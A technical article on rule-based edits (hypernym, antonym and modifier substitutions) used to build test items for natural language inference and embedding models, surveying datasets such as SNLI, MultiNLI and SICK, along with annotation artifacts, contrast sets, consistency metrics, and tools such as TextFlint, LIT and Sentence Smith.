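# Rule-based edits for testing language models: hypernyms, antonyms and added modifiers

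## What a controlled edit is and why tests use them

A controlled edit is a small change to a test sentence that alters one known thing and leaves everything else the same. For example, to test whether a language model understands the word *no*, a researcher can ask the same question with and without the word and check whether the model's answer changes when it should. Linguists have long written pairs like this by hand, but a program can also make them by rule. It can replace a word with a more general one (a hypernym, as *animal* is of *dog*) or one of opposite meaning (an antonym, as *large* is of *small*), or it can add a modifier such as an adjective. If a second rule determines the correct answer after the change, the program can produce thousands of test items with their answers.

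Most of the work on such edits uses natural language inference (NLI), a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. The possible answers are usually *entailment* (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be true), *contradiction* (if the premise is true, the hypothesis must be false), and *neutral* (the premise doesn't determine whether the hypothesis is true). The answer treated as correct is called the gold label. Some test sets merge contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment.

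### SNLI and MultiNLI

The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, made NLI a standard test for neural networks. It has 570,152 sentence pairs, roughly a hundred times as many as any comparable resource at the time. The premises are photo captions. About 2,500 crowd workers, who saw the caption but not the photo, wrote three new captions for each: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. In the example they were given, the caption describes two dogs running through a field, and a worker could write that there are animals outdoors (entailment), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), or that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

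For about a tenth of the pairs in SNLI, four more workers chose a label, and the gold label is the one that at least three of the five people picked. All five agreed on only 58% of these pairs. Because gold labels reflect human judgment, they may differ from the labels a logician would give.

When a program swaps a word for its opposite, people can disagree about the correct label because it may be unclear whether both sentences describe the same event. For example, the premise might be "A boat sank in the Pacific" and the hypothesis "A boat sank in the Atlantic." The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same sinking, and are neutral otherwise. Bowman and colleagues reduced this problem by tying both sentences to one photo, so that workers could normally assume a single scene.

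Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed with MultiNLI, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They collected its 433,000 pairs in much the same way, but took the premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government documents. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so researchers usually report a "matched" score for those five and a "mismatched" score for the other five.

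### Right answers without the premise

Two groups tested these datasets by hiding the premise. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a basic text classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only which words and word pairs occur. It picked the right label for 67.0% of the SNLI test set, and for 53.9% (matched) and 52.3% (mismatched) of MultiNLI. Always guessing the most common label scores about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural model on ten datasets. The model clearly beat guessing the most common label on six of them, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MultiNLI.

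These classifiers never saw the premise, so they could not have been inferring whether the hypothesis followed from it. They had instead learned patterns in how the crowd workers wrote, which Gururangan and colleagues called annotation artifacts. A worker in a hurry to write a true caption makes the original vaguer, so *animal*, *instrument* and *outdoors* are associated with entailment. To write a caption that might be true, the worker adds a detail, so words like *tall*, *sad* and *because* are associated with neutral. *Nobody*, *no* and *never* are associated with contradiction, as is *sleeping*, which is incompatible with nearly anything else a person in a photo might be doing. Length also helps predict the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral.

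These shortcuts resemble the edits a program would make by rule. Replacing *dog* with *animal* creates a real entailment, but the word *animal* is also a clue to the label. A model that answers "entailment" may have worked out that every dog is an animal, or it may have learned that *animal* tends to come with that label. Its overall score doesn't show which. To see how much of the success of good models came from easy cases, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and a hard part, which it had not. The best of their three models scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, but 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part.

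The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the artifacts come from the data, and newer data has them too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) studied NLI items written by language models instead of people. A classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses reached 72% on SNLI and 88% on items written by GPT-4, so GPT-4 had apparently reproduced and exaggerated the crowd workers' habits. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) counted word pairs and found that *nobody is* always came with the contradiction label.

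Hiding the premise has since become a routine check on new datasets. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a test of cultural knowledge about Southeast Asia, reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% without the premise, against a chance level of 33.3%. These scores are perhaps less reassuring than they look. F1 combines precision and recall, and its average over three labels is well below a third for any model that always answers "neutral".

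### Changing one thing at a time

Throwing out the easy items is a poor remedy. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that removing every contradiction that contains the word *no* creates a new artifact, because *no* then appears mostly in neutral and entailment items. Throwing out easy items would also remove good inferences, such as the one from *dog* to *animal*. The problem is how cues and labels go together across the whole set, not a fault in any single item, and Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the cues across the labels instead.

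A controlled edit balances cues one item at a time. If two test items share every word but one, cues in the shared words cannot explain why a model answers the two differently. If the correct answers also differ, a model that relies only on the shared words will get at least one of them wrong. Naturally collected data contains few pairs this close, so anyone who wants many of them has to make them. Williams and colleagues found that the hypothesis differs from its premise only by one added, replaced or moved word in 1.6% of cases in SNLI and 1.2% in MultiNLI.

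A program needs two rules to make controlled edits. An *edit operator* chooses a position in a sentence and changes the text there. A *label rule* gives the gold label for the edited sentence. An edit is *label-preserving* if the gold label should stay the same and *label-changing* if it should become a specified different label.

*Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)* (Li, Shengshuo and colleagues, 2020) gives examples of edits that preserve the label and edits that change it. The premise "Alice is driving a car" contradicts the hypothesis "Alice is playing piano". Rephrasing both sentences as "It is Alice who is…" preserves the contradiction label. Adding *may* to the premise changes the label to neutral, because someone who may be driving may instead be playing piano.

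An operator can also build an NLI item from a single sentence, with the original as premise and the edited version as hypothesis. The running examples are "A child saw a small dog" and "No child saw a small dog", and the table gives the gold label for three edits to each.

| Edit that produces the hypothesis | Premise: "A child saw a small dog" | Premise: "No child saw a small dog" |
|---|---|---|
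| *dog* becomes *animal* | entailment | neutral |
| *small* becomes *large* | neutral (contradiction if both sentences must be about the same dog) | neutral |
| *brown* goes in before *dog* | neutral | entailment |

Replacing *dog* with *animal* in "A child saw a small dog" keeps the sentence true, assuming that a small dog is a small animal (a small elephant would not be). The same edit can make "No child saw a small dog" false, because a child may have seen a small cat. Adding *brown* before *dog* has the opposite effect. It can make the first sentence false, because the dog may have been black, but it keeps the second true, because if no child saw a small dog, no child saw a small brown one. The word *no* reverses the effect of each edit because it changes the polarity of the position where *dog* stands, that is, whether a more general or a more specific word can go there and keep the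 sentence true.

A classifier that has learned to answer "entailment" whenever *animal* appears gets half of the first row right. One that treats *no* as a sign of contradiction gets the whole right-hand column wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the two hypotheses in each row still differ in their first word, and an edit can introduce confounds, which are features that vary with the tested one and could explain the score instead.

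To make the edit in the first row, a program needs data showing that *animal* is more general than *dog*. The usual source is WordNet, a lexical database of English developed at Princeton University. WordNet groups words into sets of synonyms, one set per sense, and links each set to more general and more specific ones. The links from *dog* lead up through *canine* and *mammal*, among others, to *animal*. WordNet also records antonym pairs such as *small* and *large*. A word with several senses belongs to several sets (*dog* can also mean a kind of sausage), so the program has to select a sense before following any links.

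### Two forerunners

Tests of this general kind are older than neural NLI models. The FraCaS problems, which a consortium of semanticists published in January 1996, are a hand-built collection of 346, according to Stanford NLP's *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. Each has one to five premises and a question to answer with yes, no or don't know. In one, the premise is "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature" and the question is whether an Irishman won a Nobel prize. The answers correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutral, and Bill MacCartney later turned the questions into statements to match the form of other NLI items. The collection covers phenomena one at a time, including quantifiers, negation, comparatives and adjectives. In a survey of diagnostic datasets, AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) praise this coverage but consider the set too small to generalise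 from.

The SICK dataset, which Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014) presented in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, came closer to automatic editing. To build its roughly 10,000 sentence pairs, they simplified and expanded existing sentences by rule, producing variants that are hard to tell apart without attending to grammar. These rules were something like edit operators, but they did not determine the labels, which came from crowd workers who judged the finished pairs.

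The evidence is mixed on whether the rules removed the artifacts. The hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues did no better on SICK than always guessing the most common label, at 56.9%, but this may only mean that SICK's 4,500 training pairs were too few for a neural model to learn from. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work by Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier, which found that negation, word overlap and hypernyms predicted SICK's labels very well. The rules may have only replaced shortcuts in the hypothesis with shortcuts in the relation between the two sentences.

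### Contrast sets

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend comparing near-identical items as a general practice. They ask dataset makers to slightly alter items from their own test sets, in ways that typically change the gold label. In one example, a caption correctly describes a picture of two chow dogs standing face to face. It becomes false when *cats* replaces *chow dogs*, or *three* replaces *two*.

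Formally, let *x* be the original item and *d* a measure of distance between items. A contrast set C(*x*) is any sample of pairs (*x′*, *y′*) where *d*(*x*, *x′*) < ε for some small ε and *y′* is the correct label of *x′*. Usually *y′* differs from the label of *x*. In practice, Gardner and colleagues did not compute *d* and relied on experts to judge what counts as a small change.

A contrast set differs from an adversarial example, where someone edits the input to change the model's answer without changing the correct one. Failing a contrast set shows that the model's boundary between labels is in the wrong place, but passing does not show that the boundary is right, since nobody can write out every possible neighbour of an item.

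Across ten datasets, models that were near the best of their time scored between 5 and 26 points lower on the altered items than on the originals. The researchers also tested people on four of the datasets. People did about as well on the altered items as on the originals in two of them, and scored 3 and 7 points lower in the other two.

The experts needed one to three minutes per item for most datasets, or up to 50 hours for a thousand items. Gardner and colleagues doubted that rules could replace them. They thought programs could handle the easier edits, but that in most cases a rule that changes an item's label "presupposes a model that can already perform the intended task". Label rules are an attempt to get around this objection. Each rule specifies only how one particular edit affects the label, so applying it doesn't require a full understanding of every sentence, and it can skip sentences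 where the effect is unclear.

Li and colleagues, who generated their contrast sets with a program later the same year, widened the definition to include edits that preserve the label as well as those that change it. Both definitions are now in use, and the difference affects how to interpret a score.

### Four ways to score the answers

Suppose a model answers ten items and then an edited version of each. The table sorts the ten pairs by whether the model was right. It also shows whether the model gave the same answer to both versions, first if the edit preserves the label and then if it changes the label. For simplicity, assume that under a label-preserving edit the model repeats its answer when it is wrong both times, and that under a label-changing edit it repeats its answer whenever it is wrong at least once.

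| Original item | Edited item | Pairs | Answers if the edit preserves the label | Answers if the edit changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 6 | same | different |
| right | wrong | 2 | different | same |
| wrong | right | 1 | different | same |
| wrong | wrong | 1 | same | same |

- *Accuracy on edited items* is the share of edited items the model gets right: 7 of 10, against 8 of 10 for the originals.
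- *Consistency* is the share of pairs with the same prediction before and after, right or wrong. It is 7 of 10 for the label-preserving edit and 4 of 10 for the label-changing one.
- *Flip rate* is the share of pairs where the prediction changes, so it is one minus consistency: 3 of 10 and 6 of 10.
- *Contrast consistency* is the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every item right, the original included. Here each set is one pair, and the figure is 6 of 10 for both kinds of edit.

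High consistency is desirable only when the edit should leave the label unchanged. If the edit should change the label, a perfect model has a consistency of 0%, while a model that predicts "neutral" for every example has a consistency of 100%.

Flip rate and loss of accuracy can also differ. In the label-preserving case above, three predictions change but accuracy falls by only one item, because one of the changes corrects a mistake. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (Zhao and Yang, 2026) reports a real example, in which false health claims were inserted into prompts. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other lost 8.

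Contrast consistency avoids the difficulty with changing labels, but it depends on the size of the set. Someone guessing at random among three labels gets a single item right a third of the time, both items in a pair right one time in nine, and all items in a set of three right one time in 27. On the picture captions, the model that Gardner and colleagues tested scored 76.4% on the original items and 61.1% on the altered ones, but it got every item in a set right only 30.1% of the time.

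Published figures do not always match their stated definitions. Li and colleagues define consistency as making the same prediction before and after an edit, whether or not it is correct. One of their edits changes the label by putting the premise in the future tense and the hypothesis in the past. For this edit, they report that a retrained model was right on 93.7% of the originals and 99.1% of the edited items, with a consistency of 92.8%. A model that gets both versions right must change its prediction, so with accuracy this high, few predictions can have stayed the same. The 92.8% is much more likely to be the share of pairs the model got right both times, which is called contrast consistency.

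## How a program finds the place to edit and rebuilds the sentence

An edit operator has to change the right part of a sentence and leave the result grammatical. The simplest operators treat the sentence as a list of words and replace one of them. Others first work out the sentence's grammatical structure, and some convert the sentence into a representation of its meaning, edit that, and generate a new sentence. The extra analysis allows more kinds of edit, but each step can introduce errors.

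### Replacing one word

To turn "A child saw a small dog" into "A child saw a large dog", a program needs only the part of speech of *small*, the word's sense in this sentence, and an antonym for that sense, which it can look up in WordNet.

Gui, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *TextFlint*, describe a toolkit with many edits of this kind. It offers 20 general-purpose edits and 60 for particular tasks, including one that makes NLI items out of antonyms. The TextFlint code for that operator works as follows:

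1. It takes an item with the label entailment and goes through the words of the premise, skipping any that don't also occur in the hypothesis.
2. It picks a sense for each word with the Lesk algorithm, which chooses the sense whose dictionary definition shares the most words with the sentence.
3. If WordNet lists a one-word antonym for that sense, the operator makes a copy of the premise and puts the antonym in place of the word.
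4. The copy becomes the new hypothesis, with the label contradiction. The operator discards the old hypothesis.

This operator would not change *small*. WordNet divides adjectives into heads, which have antonym links, and satellites, which are grouped under a head of similar meaning, as *tiny* is under *small*. The code accepts nouns and satellites but not heads, and *small* in its ordinary sense is a head. Satellites have no antonyms of their own, so nearly all the words the operator changes are nouns. In the running example, it might replace *child* with *parent*, which WordNet lists as the antonym of *child* in the sense of "offspring", to give "A parent saw a small dog". TextFlint also has a general antonym operator, which replaces only adjectives and could change *small* to *large*.

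Choosing the right sense of a word is difficult. In the TextFlint documentation's example of the Lesk algorithm, the sentence is "I went to the bank to deposit money", and the algorithm interprets *bank* as a container for keeping money at home, such as a piggy bank. The antonym operator includes a patch that blocks the antonym *civilian*, apparently to prevent a similar mistake, because WordNet lists *civilian* as the opposite of *man* in the sense of "serviceman".

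Even with the right sense, the new word may not fit the sentence. Replacing *child* with the more general *individual* gives "A individual saw a small dog". WordNet stores words in their base form, so a plural such as *dogs* would become the singular *animal*. The TextFlint operator corrects neither error. It also replaces the first matching string of letters, even if it is part of a longer word, so replacing *man* with *woman* in "The manager greeted a man" would produce "The womanager greeted a man".

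More recent programs correct some of this. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, use synonym replacement to find out whether a question is ambiguous. Their program takes the most frequent WordNet sense of a word, drops rare and multi-word synonyms, and puts the replacement into the same tense, number or degree as the original. The replacement then has the right ending but may still not fit the sentence. Replacing *won* with *prevailed* keeps the past tense, but "Who prevailed the game?" is ungrammatical because *prevail* doesn't take an object.

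A program can also filter out bad sentences instead of repairing them. In *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, Wu and Last (2025) use word vectors to choose the antonym most similar to the rest of the sentence. They discard the edited sentence if a grammar checker or a classifier trained on acceptability judgements rejects it. The filter catches results such as "She'll be sure to arrive the lights off for you", where *arrive* is the opposite of a different sense of *leave*. It misses others, especially when the word has several senses or belongs to a fixed phrase. When Wu and Last checked 200 edited sentences by hand, 82% of those the classifier had accepted were acceptable.

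Gui and colleagues tested eight models on MultiNLI items edited with TextFlint's antonym rule, and average accuracy fell from 88.6% on the original items to 65.3% on the edited ones. The best model scored 75.7% on the edited items and the worst 50.2%. Every original item was an entailment, and every edited item counts as a contradiction, though its two sentences differ in only one word. A model that predicts entailment whenever the two sentences share most of their words would therefore get the edited items wrong. But some of the 23-point drop may come from bad items, since "A child saw a small dog" doesn't contradict "A parent saw a small dog".

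### Editing a parse

To add a modifier or move a phrase, a program needs information about how the words fit together. A dependency parse links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation. In "A child saw a small dog", *child* is the subject of *saw*, *dog* is its object, and *small* is an adjectival modifier of *dog*. With this parse, a program can insert *brown* beside *small*, delete *small*, or move *a small dog* to the front to make a passive sentence.

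*Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) describes a program that used dependency relations to find the adjectives, numerals and demonstratives attached to each noun in about six million sentences. If an adverb modified an adjective, as in *very large*, the program kept the two together. It found 148,367 sentences with complex noun phrases and produced 664,272 rewritten versions of them. The parser sometimes mislabeled *that* in a noun phrase as a conjunction, so the program filtered out sentences with this error.

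After parsing a sentence, a program still has to produce the words of the new one. To make the example sentence passive, it has to change *saw* to *was seen* and add *by*. Some older systems did this by rule. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) describes one that transforms the dependency tree and generates a paraphrase from it. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, use a language model instead. Their program parses the sentence, identifies the subject, object and other parts of the main clause, and checks by rule which changes are possible. It then picks one at random, and Llama-3.3-70B writes the new sentence from the original, the extracted parts and a template for the change.

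Categorial grammar, another way to represent structure, gives each word a type that determines what it can combine with. *Dog* is a noun, N. *Small* has the type N/N, which means that it combines with a noun on its right to form another noun. *A* has the type NP/N, so it turns *small dog* into a noun phrase. *Brown* is also an N/N, so a program can insert it anywhere that type fits. The types ensure that the words can combine, but not that the result sounds natural. They allow "a brown small dog" as well as "a small brown dog."

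Both kinds of parse can be wrong. In "A child saw a small dog with a telescope", a parser might attach the telescope to the dog. A program that used this parse would produce the passive sentence "A small dog with a telescope was seen by a child", which has a different meaning.

Moving phrases can also change the scope of words such as *no* and *every*, meaning how much of the sentence they apply to. "No child saw a small dog" is false if any child saw any small dog. Its passive, "A small dog was seen by no child", can also mean that there is a particular small dog that no child saw. That can be true even if a child saw a different small dog, so a label rule that treats the passive as equivalent could assign the wrong label.

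### How LIT edits a sentence

The LIT system of Li and colleagues edits a representation of the sentence's meaning, then uses the English Resource Grammar (ERG) to turn the edited representation back into English. The ERG is hand-written and took more than twenty years of human work. A program called ACE uses it to parse and generate sentences.

For each sentence, the parser produces a syntax tree and a list of predicates, which are roughly the meanings of the words. Each predicate has a label, and variables stand for the people, things and events involved. The output also records which predicate is at the top of the sentence, which event the whole sentence describes, and features such as tense.

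Li and colleagues demonstrate their rules with an it-cleft, such as "It is Alice who saw Bob". The rule adds a predicate for *be* and makes it the top of the sentence. Its two arguments are Alice and the original act of seeing. The table gives the details, where *x* marks a person, *e* an event and *h* a label.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicates | *Alice* (x3); *Bob* (x9); *see* (label h1, event e2, arguments x3 and x9) | the same, plus *be* (label h14, event e15, arguments x3 and h1) |
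| Top of the sentence | h1 | h14 |
| Main event | e2, past tense | e15, present tense |
| Sentence | "Alice saw Bob" | "It is Alice who saw Bob" |

ACE then generates every sentence that the grammar allows for the new representation. The same rule would turn the running example into "It is a child who saw a small dog". If an edit produces a representation with no grammatical sentence, such as one for "Alice may will see Bob", ACE generates nothing and the edit fails. If ACE generates several sentences, LIT keeps the one that the language model GPT-2 rates most probable.

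The grammar handles agreement and verb forms, which the program would otherwise have to repair. It can't detect sentences that are grammatical but odd, such as "It is not the man that a hat is being worn by", which LIT produced from "The man isn't wearing a hat". The representation has constraints on scope, but scope is still a problem because one representation can fit several readings. When LIT made "A woman is riding a bike" both negative and passive, it produced "A bike is being ridden by no woman", which has the same ambiguity as the passive with the small dog.

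LIT's seven rules cover yes/no questions, it-clefts, tense and aspect, modality (adding *may*), negation, passives, and swapping subject and object. None of them replaces a word with a hypernym or an antonym. In principle a rule could replace the predicate for *dog* with the one for *animal*, but Li and colleagues didn't write one, so their results are evidence about this kind of method but not about hypernym or antonym edits.

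The system could transform both sentences in only 21.0% of MultiNLI pairs and 19.7% of SNLI pairs. Parsing failures are probably only part of the reason. The grammar covers 82.6% of the sentences in a standard collection of *Wall Street Journal* text, and at that rate both sentences of a pair would parse about 68% of the time. Another likely reason is that many captions have no main verb, as in "A soccer game with multiple males playing", so the rules for tense and *may* have nothing to change. Li and colleagues note that the grammar is more likely to fail on complicated sentences, so the edited test sets may contain disproportionately many simple ones.

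### How RoBERTa did on LIT's items

Li and colleagues tested several models on the edited items. RoBERTa-large, released in 2019, did best on ordinary MultiNLI. The table gives its accuracy on the matched part of MultiNLI after training on the original data alone and after training that also included edited items. The table leaves out the published consistency scores because, as noted earlier, those for label-changing edits don't fit their stated definition.

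| Edit | Pairs | Original items | Edited items | Edited items, after training on edited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis in different tenses (future and past) | 221 | 93.2% | 5.4% | 99.1% |
| The same with the tenses the other way round | 262 | 91.6% | 42.0% | 99.6% |
| *May* added to the premise | about 1,000 | 90.9% | 15.1% | 99.1% |
| Both sentences become it-clefts | about 1,000 | 91.9% | 85.2% | 89.8% |
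| Both sentences become passive | 236 | 95.3% | 91.0% | 91.9% |

The paper's text and its table of examples differ on which order of tenses gave the 5.4%. In the table, the premise is in the future tense and the hypothesis is in the past.

The gold label for every edited item in the first three rows is neutral, so an accuracy of 5.4% means that RoBERTa answered "neutral" on about one item in twenty, far less often than it would have by guessing. It had apparently learned to ignore tense and *may*, which its training data helps explain. In the part of MultiNLI that LIT could transform, Li and colleagues found no pairs that combined past and future tense, and *may* occurred in only 0.58% of sentences. Clefts and passives leave the label unchanged, so ignoring them doesn't lower a model's accuracy.

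Training on edited items brought accuracy on the label-changing edits to about 99%, while accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI stayed at 90%. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a model can get the label-changing items right by recognising the edit, because the answer is always "neutral". The high accuracy therefore doesn't establish that the model had learned what tense and *may* mean.

Li and colleagues also tested the retrained model on combinations of edits that were not in the training data. When they split the tenses and made the sentences passive, the model scored 94.9% and 98.4%, depending on the order of the tenses. With it-clefts instead of passives, the scores were 76.1% and 87.5%. They take this as a sign that the model had learned something systematic. But the answer is still always "neutral", so the same shortcut would work on the combined edits if the model can recognise a change of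 tense inside a cleft.

### How Sentence Smith edits a sentence

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) does replace words with hypernyms and antonyms, and it uses neural networks where LIT uses a grammar. It represents a sentence's meaning in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), a graph of who did what to whom. The graph for "A child saw a small dog" has a node for seeing, with edges to *child* as the one who sees and *dog* as the thing seen. Another edge connects *dog* to *small*.

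If *p* is the parser, *t* the edit and *g* the generator, the new sentence is *s′* = *g*(*t*(*p*(*s*))), and a user can apply several edits in a row before generating. The parser and the generator are existing models that convert sentences into graphs and graphs into sentences. Only *t* is a rule that someone wrote. There are five of them:

- *Negation* attaches a negative marker to a random node. On the node for seeing, it gives "A child didn't see a small dog".
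- *Role swap* exchanges two random nodes, as in "A small dog saw a child".
- *Underspecification* deletes a random node at the edge of the graph. Without *small*, the sentence becomes "A child saw a dog".
- *Antonym replacement* looks up a node's word in WordNet and substitutes an opposite, such as *large* for *small*.
- *Hypernym replacement* does the same with a more general word, such as *animal* for *dog*.

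Working on a graph lets the program change one word and leave the grammar to the generator, which will, for example, put "an" before "animal". But standard AMR graphs leave out tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural, so the generator has to predict them. In one published example, an antonym edit that was supposed to change only *near* to *far from* also turned *carcasses* into *the carcass*. Names can also change by mistake, as when an edit to a sentence about the British politician David Willetts renamed him David Blankts.

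AMR also records little about scope. If the program adds negation to the graph for "Every child saw a small dog", the generator could write that no child saw one or that not every child did. The graph doesn't prevent word-sense errors either. An antonym edit changed "things are going so well" to "things are stopping so well", because *stop* is the opposite of *go* in a different sense.

Sentence Smith ends with a filter. An NLI model classifies each new sentence as following from the original, contradicting it, or neither, and the user decides which results to keep. For their main experiment, Li, Michail and colleagues kept only sentences that the model classified as contradictions with more than 90% confidence. Human raters agreed that nearly all of these differed in meaning from the originals.

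### What misled the embedding models

The experiment tested 29 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each test item had an original sentence ("The snake bites the tiger"), a paraphrase ("A tiger is being bitten by a serpent") and an edited version with a different meaning ("The tiger bites the snake"). The edit misleads a model if the model rates the original as at least as similar to the edited version as to the paraphrase.

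The difficulty of the test depends heavily on the paraphrases. Li, Michail and colleagues took 1,737 items from PAWS, a dataset whose paraphrases share about 90% of their words with the original. The models chose correctly on 77% to 97% of these items. Another 11,456 items used paraphrases written by ChatGPT, which share only about 40% of their words with the original. The best model on these items, sentence-t5-large, chose correctly 82% of the time, and the worst 33%.

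The table compares the published figure for each edit with the edit's share of all test items, pooled over the two sets.

| Edit | Share of test items | Published figure for misled models |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym replacement | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Negation | 36.9% | 29.2% |
| Role swap | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Underspecification | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Hypernym replacement | 7.8% | 8.7% |

The five figures published by Li, Michail and colleagues seem to be each edit's share of all the errors, not the rate at which it caused them. The figures add up to 100%, and the paper describes hypernyms as "accounting for about 9% of embedding model confusions". However, the researchers also describe the figures as the percentage of cases in which each edit confused a model, and they conclude that negation and antonyms are the hardest for the models and hypernyms the easiest.

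If so, models erred on hypernym replacements about as often as on the average edit, since these replacements made up about 8% of the items and about 9% of the errors. Models erred more often than average on role swaps and less often on negation.

The filter probably explains the small number of hypernym items. Replacing a word with a hypernym rarely produces a contradiction. In the running examples it gives an entailment or, under *no*, a neutral pair, and a filter that keeps only contradictions should remove both. This is an inference from the design, since the paper doesn't report how many items of each kind the filter removed, but the paper's worked example is consistent with it. The program applied all five edits to "I'm happy that things are going so well", and only the negation and antonym versions passed. The filter removed the hypernym version, which replaced *things* with *attributes*,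 because it was neutral.

The hypernym items that passed are therefore likely to be unusual. In one published example, the edit replaced *sold* with *gave up* in a sentence about an auction house and a gun belt, which is hardly an ordinary step from a specific word to a general one. The filter probably affects underspecification in the same way, because deleting a detail usually leaves a sentence that follows from the original. One deletion that passed removed the word *not*, which turned a crash with an unknown cause into one with a known cause. However one interprets the 8.7%, it is weak evidence of how embedding models handle ordinary hypernym edits, such as replacing *dog* with *animal*.

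Li, Michail and colleagues also built a set from items that the NLI model classified as neutral with a probability of 50% to 80%. The ranking of the 29 models hardly changed (rank correlation 0.91), which suggests that the filter has little effect on which models do best. They didn't publish results by edit for this set, so we can't tell which edits are hardest.

### Asking a language model to make the edit

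A language model can replace the whole procedure. In *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote SNLI hypotheses to change their labels. The researchers took 500 items with each label and requested a version for each of the other two labels, which produced 3,000 new items. They checked a tenth of these by hand. The method has no edit operator or label rule, because the prompt specifies the desired label and leaves the choice of edit to the model.

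Such sentences are usually fluent, but it is harder to know what the edit changed. Kostić and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to replace words with synonyms in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while preserving technical terms. The correct answer to one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his best-known theory. The model changed it to "Ladder of necessities". Across 23 language models, accuracy fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points after synonym edits and 1.6 after edits to sentence structure. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend more on particular words than on abstract structure. Some of the difference may instead come from edits like the Maslow one, which removed the information that the question was testing.

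For antonyms, language models may not be much better than WordNet. Wu and Last used both to replace the same words in 100 sentences, then ran the results through their acceptability classifier. Of the sentences the classifier accepted, people accepted 91% of those made with WordNet and 93% to 97% of those made with three language models. Two of the models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, chose a different antonym from WordNet's more than half the time, though many of their choices were synonyms of WordNet's, such as *big* for *large*. They also made some of the same mistakes as WordNet. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones might do better.

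The editing model can also influence the result of the test. Chen and colleagues avoid language-model paraphrases because a model that rephrases an ambiguous question tends to settle on one meaning, which removes the ambiguity they want to detect. Their replacement rules don't depend on any interpretation of the question.

*Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models* (Rawal and Toneva, 2023) deliberately uses a reference model to choose synonym replacements. The method searches for the replacement that least changes the reference model's output, then checks whether other models' outputs also change little. This suits comparing models, but the resulting sentences depend on the reference model, whereas a fixed rule makes the same edit whichever model is being tested.

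### Which route suits which edit

The table compares how the methods handle the main sources of error.

| Method | Agreement and articles | Word sense | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a word (TextFlint) | the program has to repair them | the program has to guess | word order stays the same, so problems are rare |
| Edit a parse | the program or a language model has to repair them | the program has to guess if it replaces a word | moving a phrase can change it |
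| Edit an ERG representation (LIT) | the grammar supplies them | not an issue for LIT's seven rules | partly represented, but ambiguous wording can result |
| Edit an AMR graph (Sentence Smith) | the generator supplies them but may change number or tense | the program has to guess | mostly missing from the graph |
| Ask a language model | usually correct | usually correct, with some of WordNet's mistakes | depends on the model |

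For hypernyms and antonyms, replacing a word in the original sentence is usually enough. Sentence Smith and TextFlint both get their replacements from WordNet, so Sentence Smith's graph doesn't make the choice of word more reliable. Sentence Smith also rewrites the whole sentence, which can introduce differences that the test was supposed to exclude. Replacing the word directly, with a check on word sense, articles and endings, leaves the other words unchanged.

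Adding a modifier requires at least a parse, because the program has to know which noun the new word will modify. Only larger changes, such as passives and clefts, require a full grammar or a generator. A program can also avoid parsing by generating its sentences from a small grammar, but then it no longer uses naturally written text.

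## How the correct answer after an edit is computed

When an edit makes part of a sentence more general or more specific, a program can compute the new label with the *monotonicity calculus*, a small set of rules from formal semantics. Applying the rules requires knowing whether the original or the edited expression is more general and what polarity the edited position has.

### Ordering expressions by generality

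A noun applies to a set of things. The set of small dogs lies inside the set of dogs, which lies inside the set of animals. If *a* ≤ *b* means that everything *a* applies to, *b* applies to as well, then:

*small dog* ≤ *dog* ≤ *animal*

Verbs and longer phrases have the same kind of order, as in *ran quickly* ≤ *ran* ≤ *ran or walked*. Adding a restrictive modifier makes a phrase more specific and deleting one makes it more general, so the calculus treats modifier edits and hypernym edits alike. The calculus doesn't cover the change from *small* to *large*, because neither word includes the other, so antonym edits need separate rules.

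Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, describe such an order as a pre-order, meaning that every expression is ≤ itself and that if *a* ≤ *b* and *b* ≤ *c*, then *a* ≤ *c*. Because of the second property, a program can follow several WordNet links in a row and still end at a more general word.

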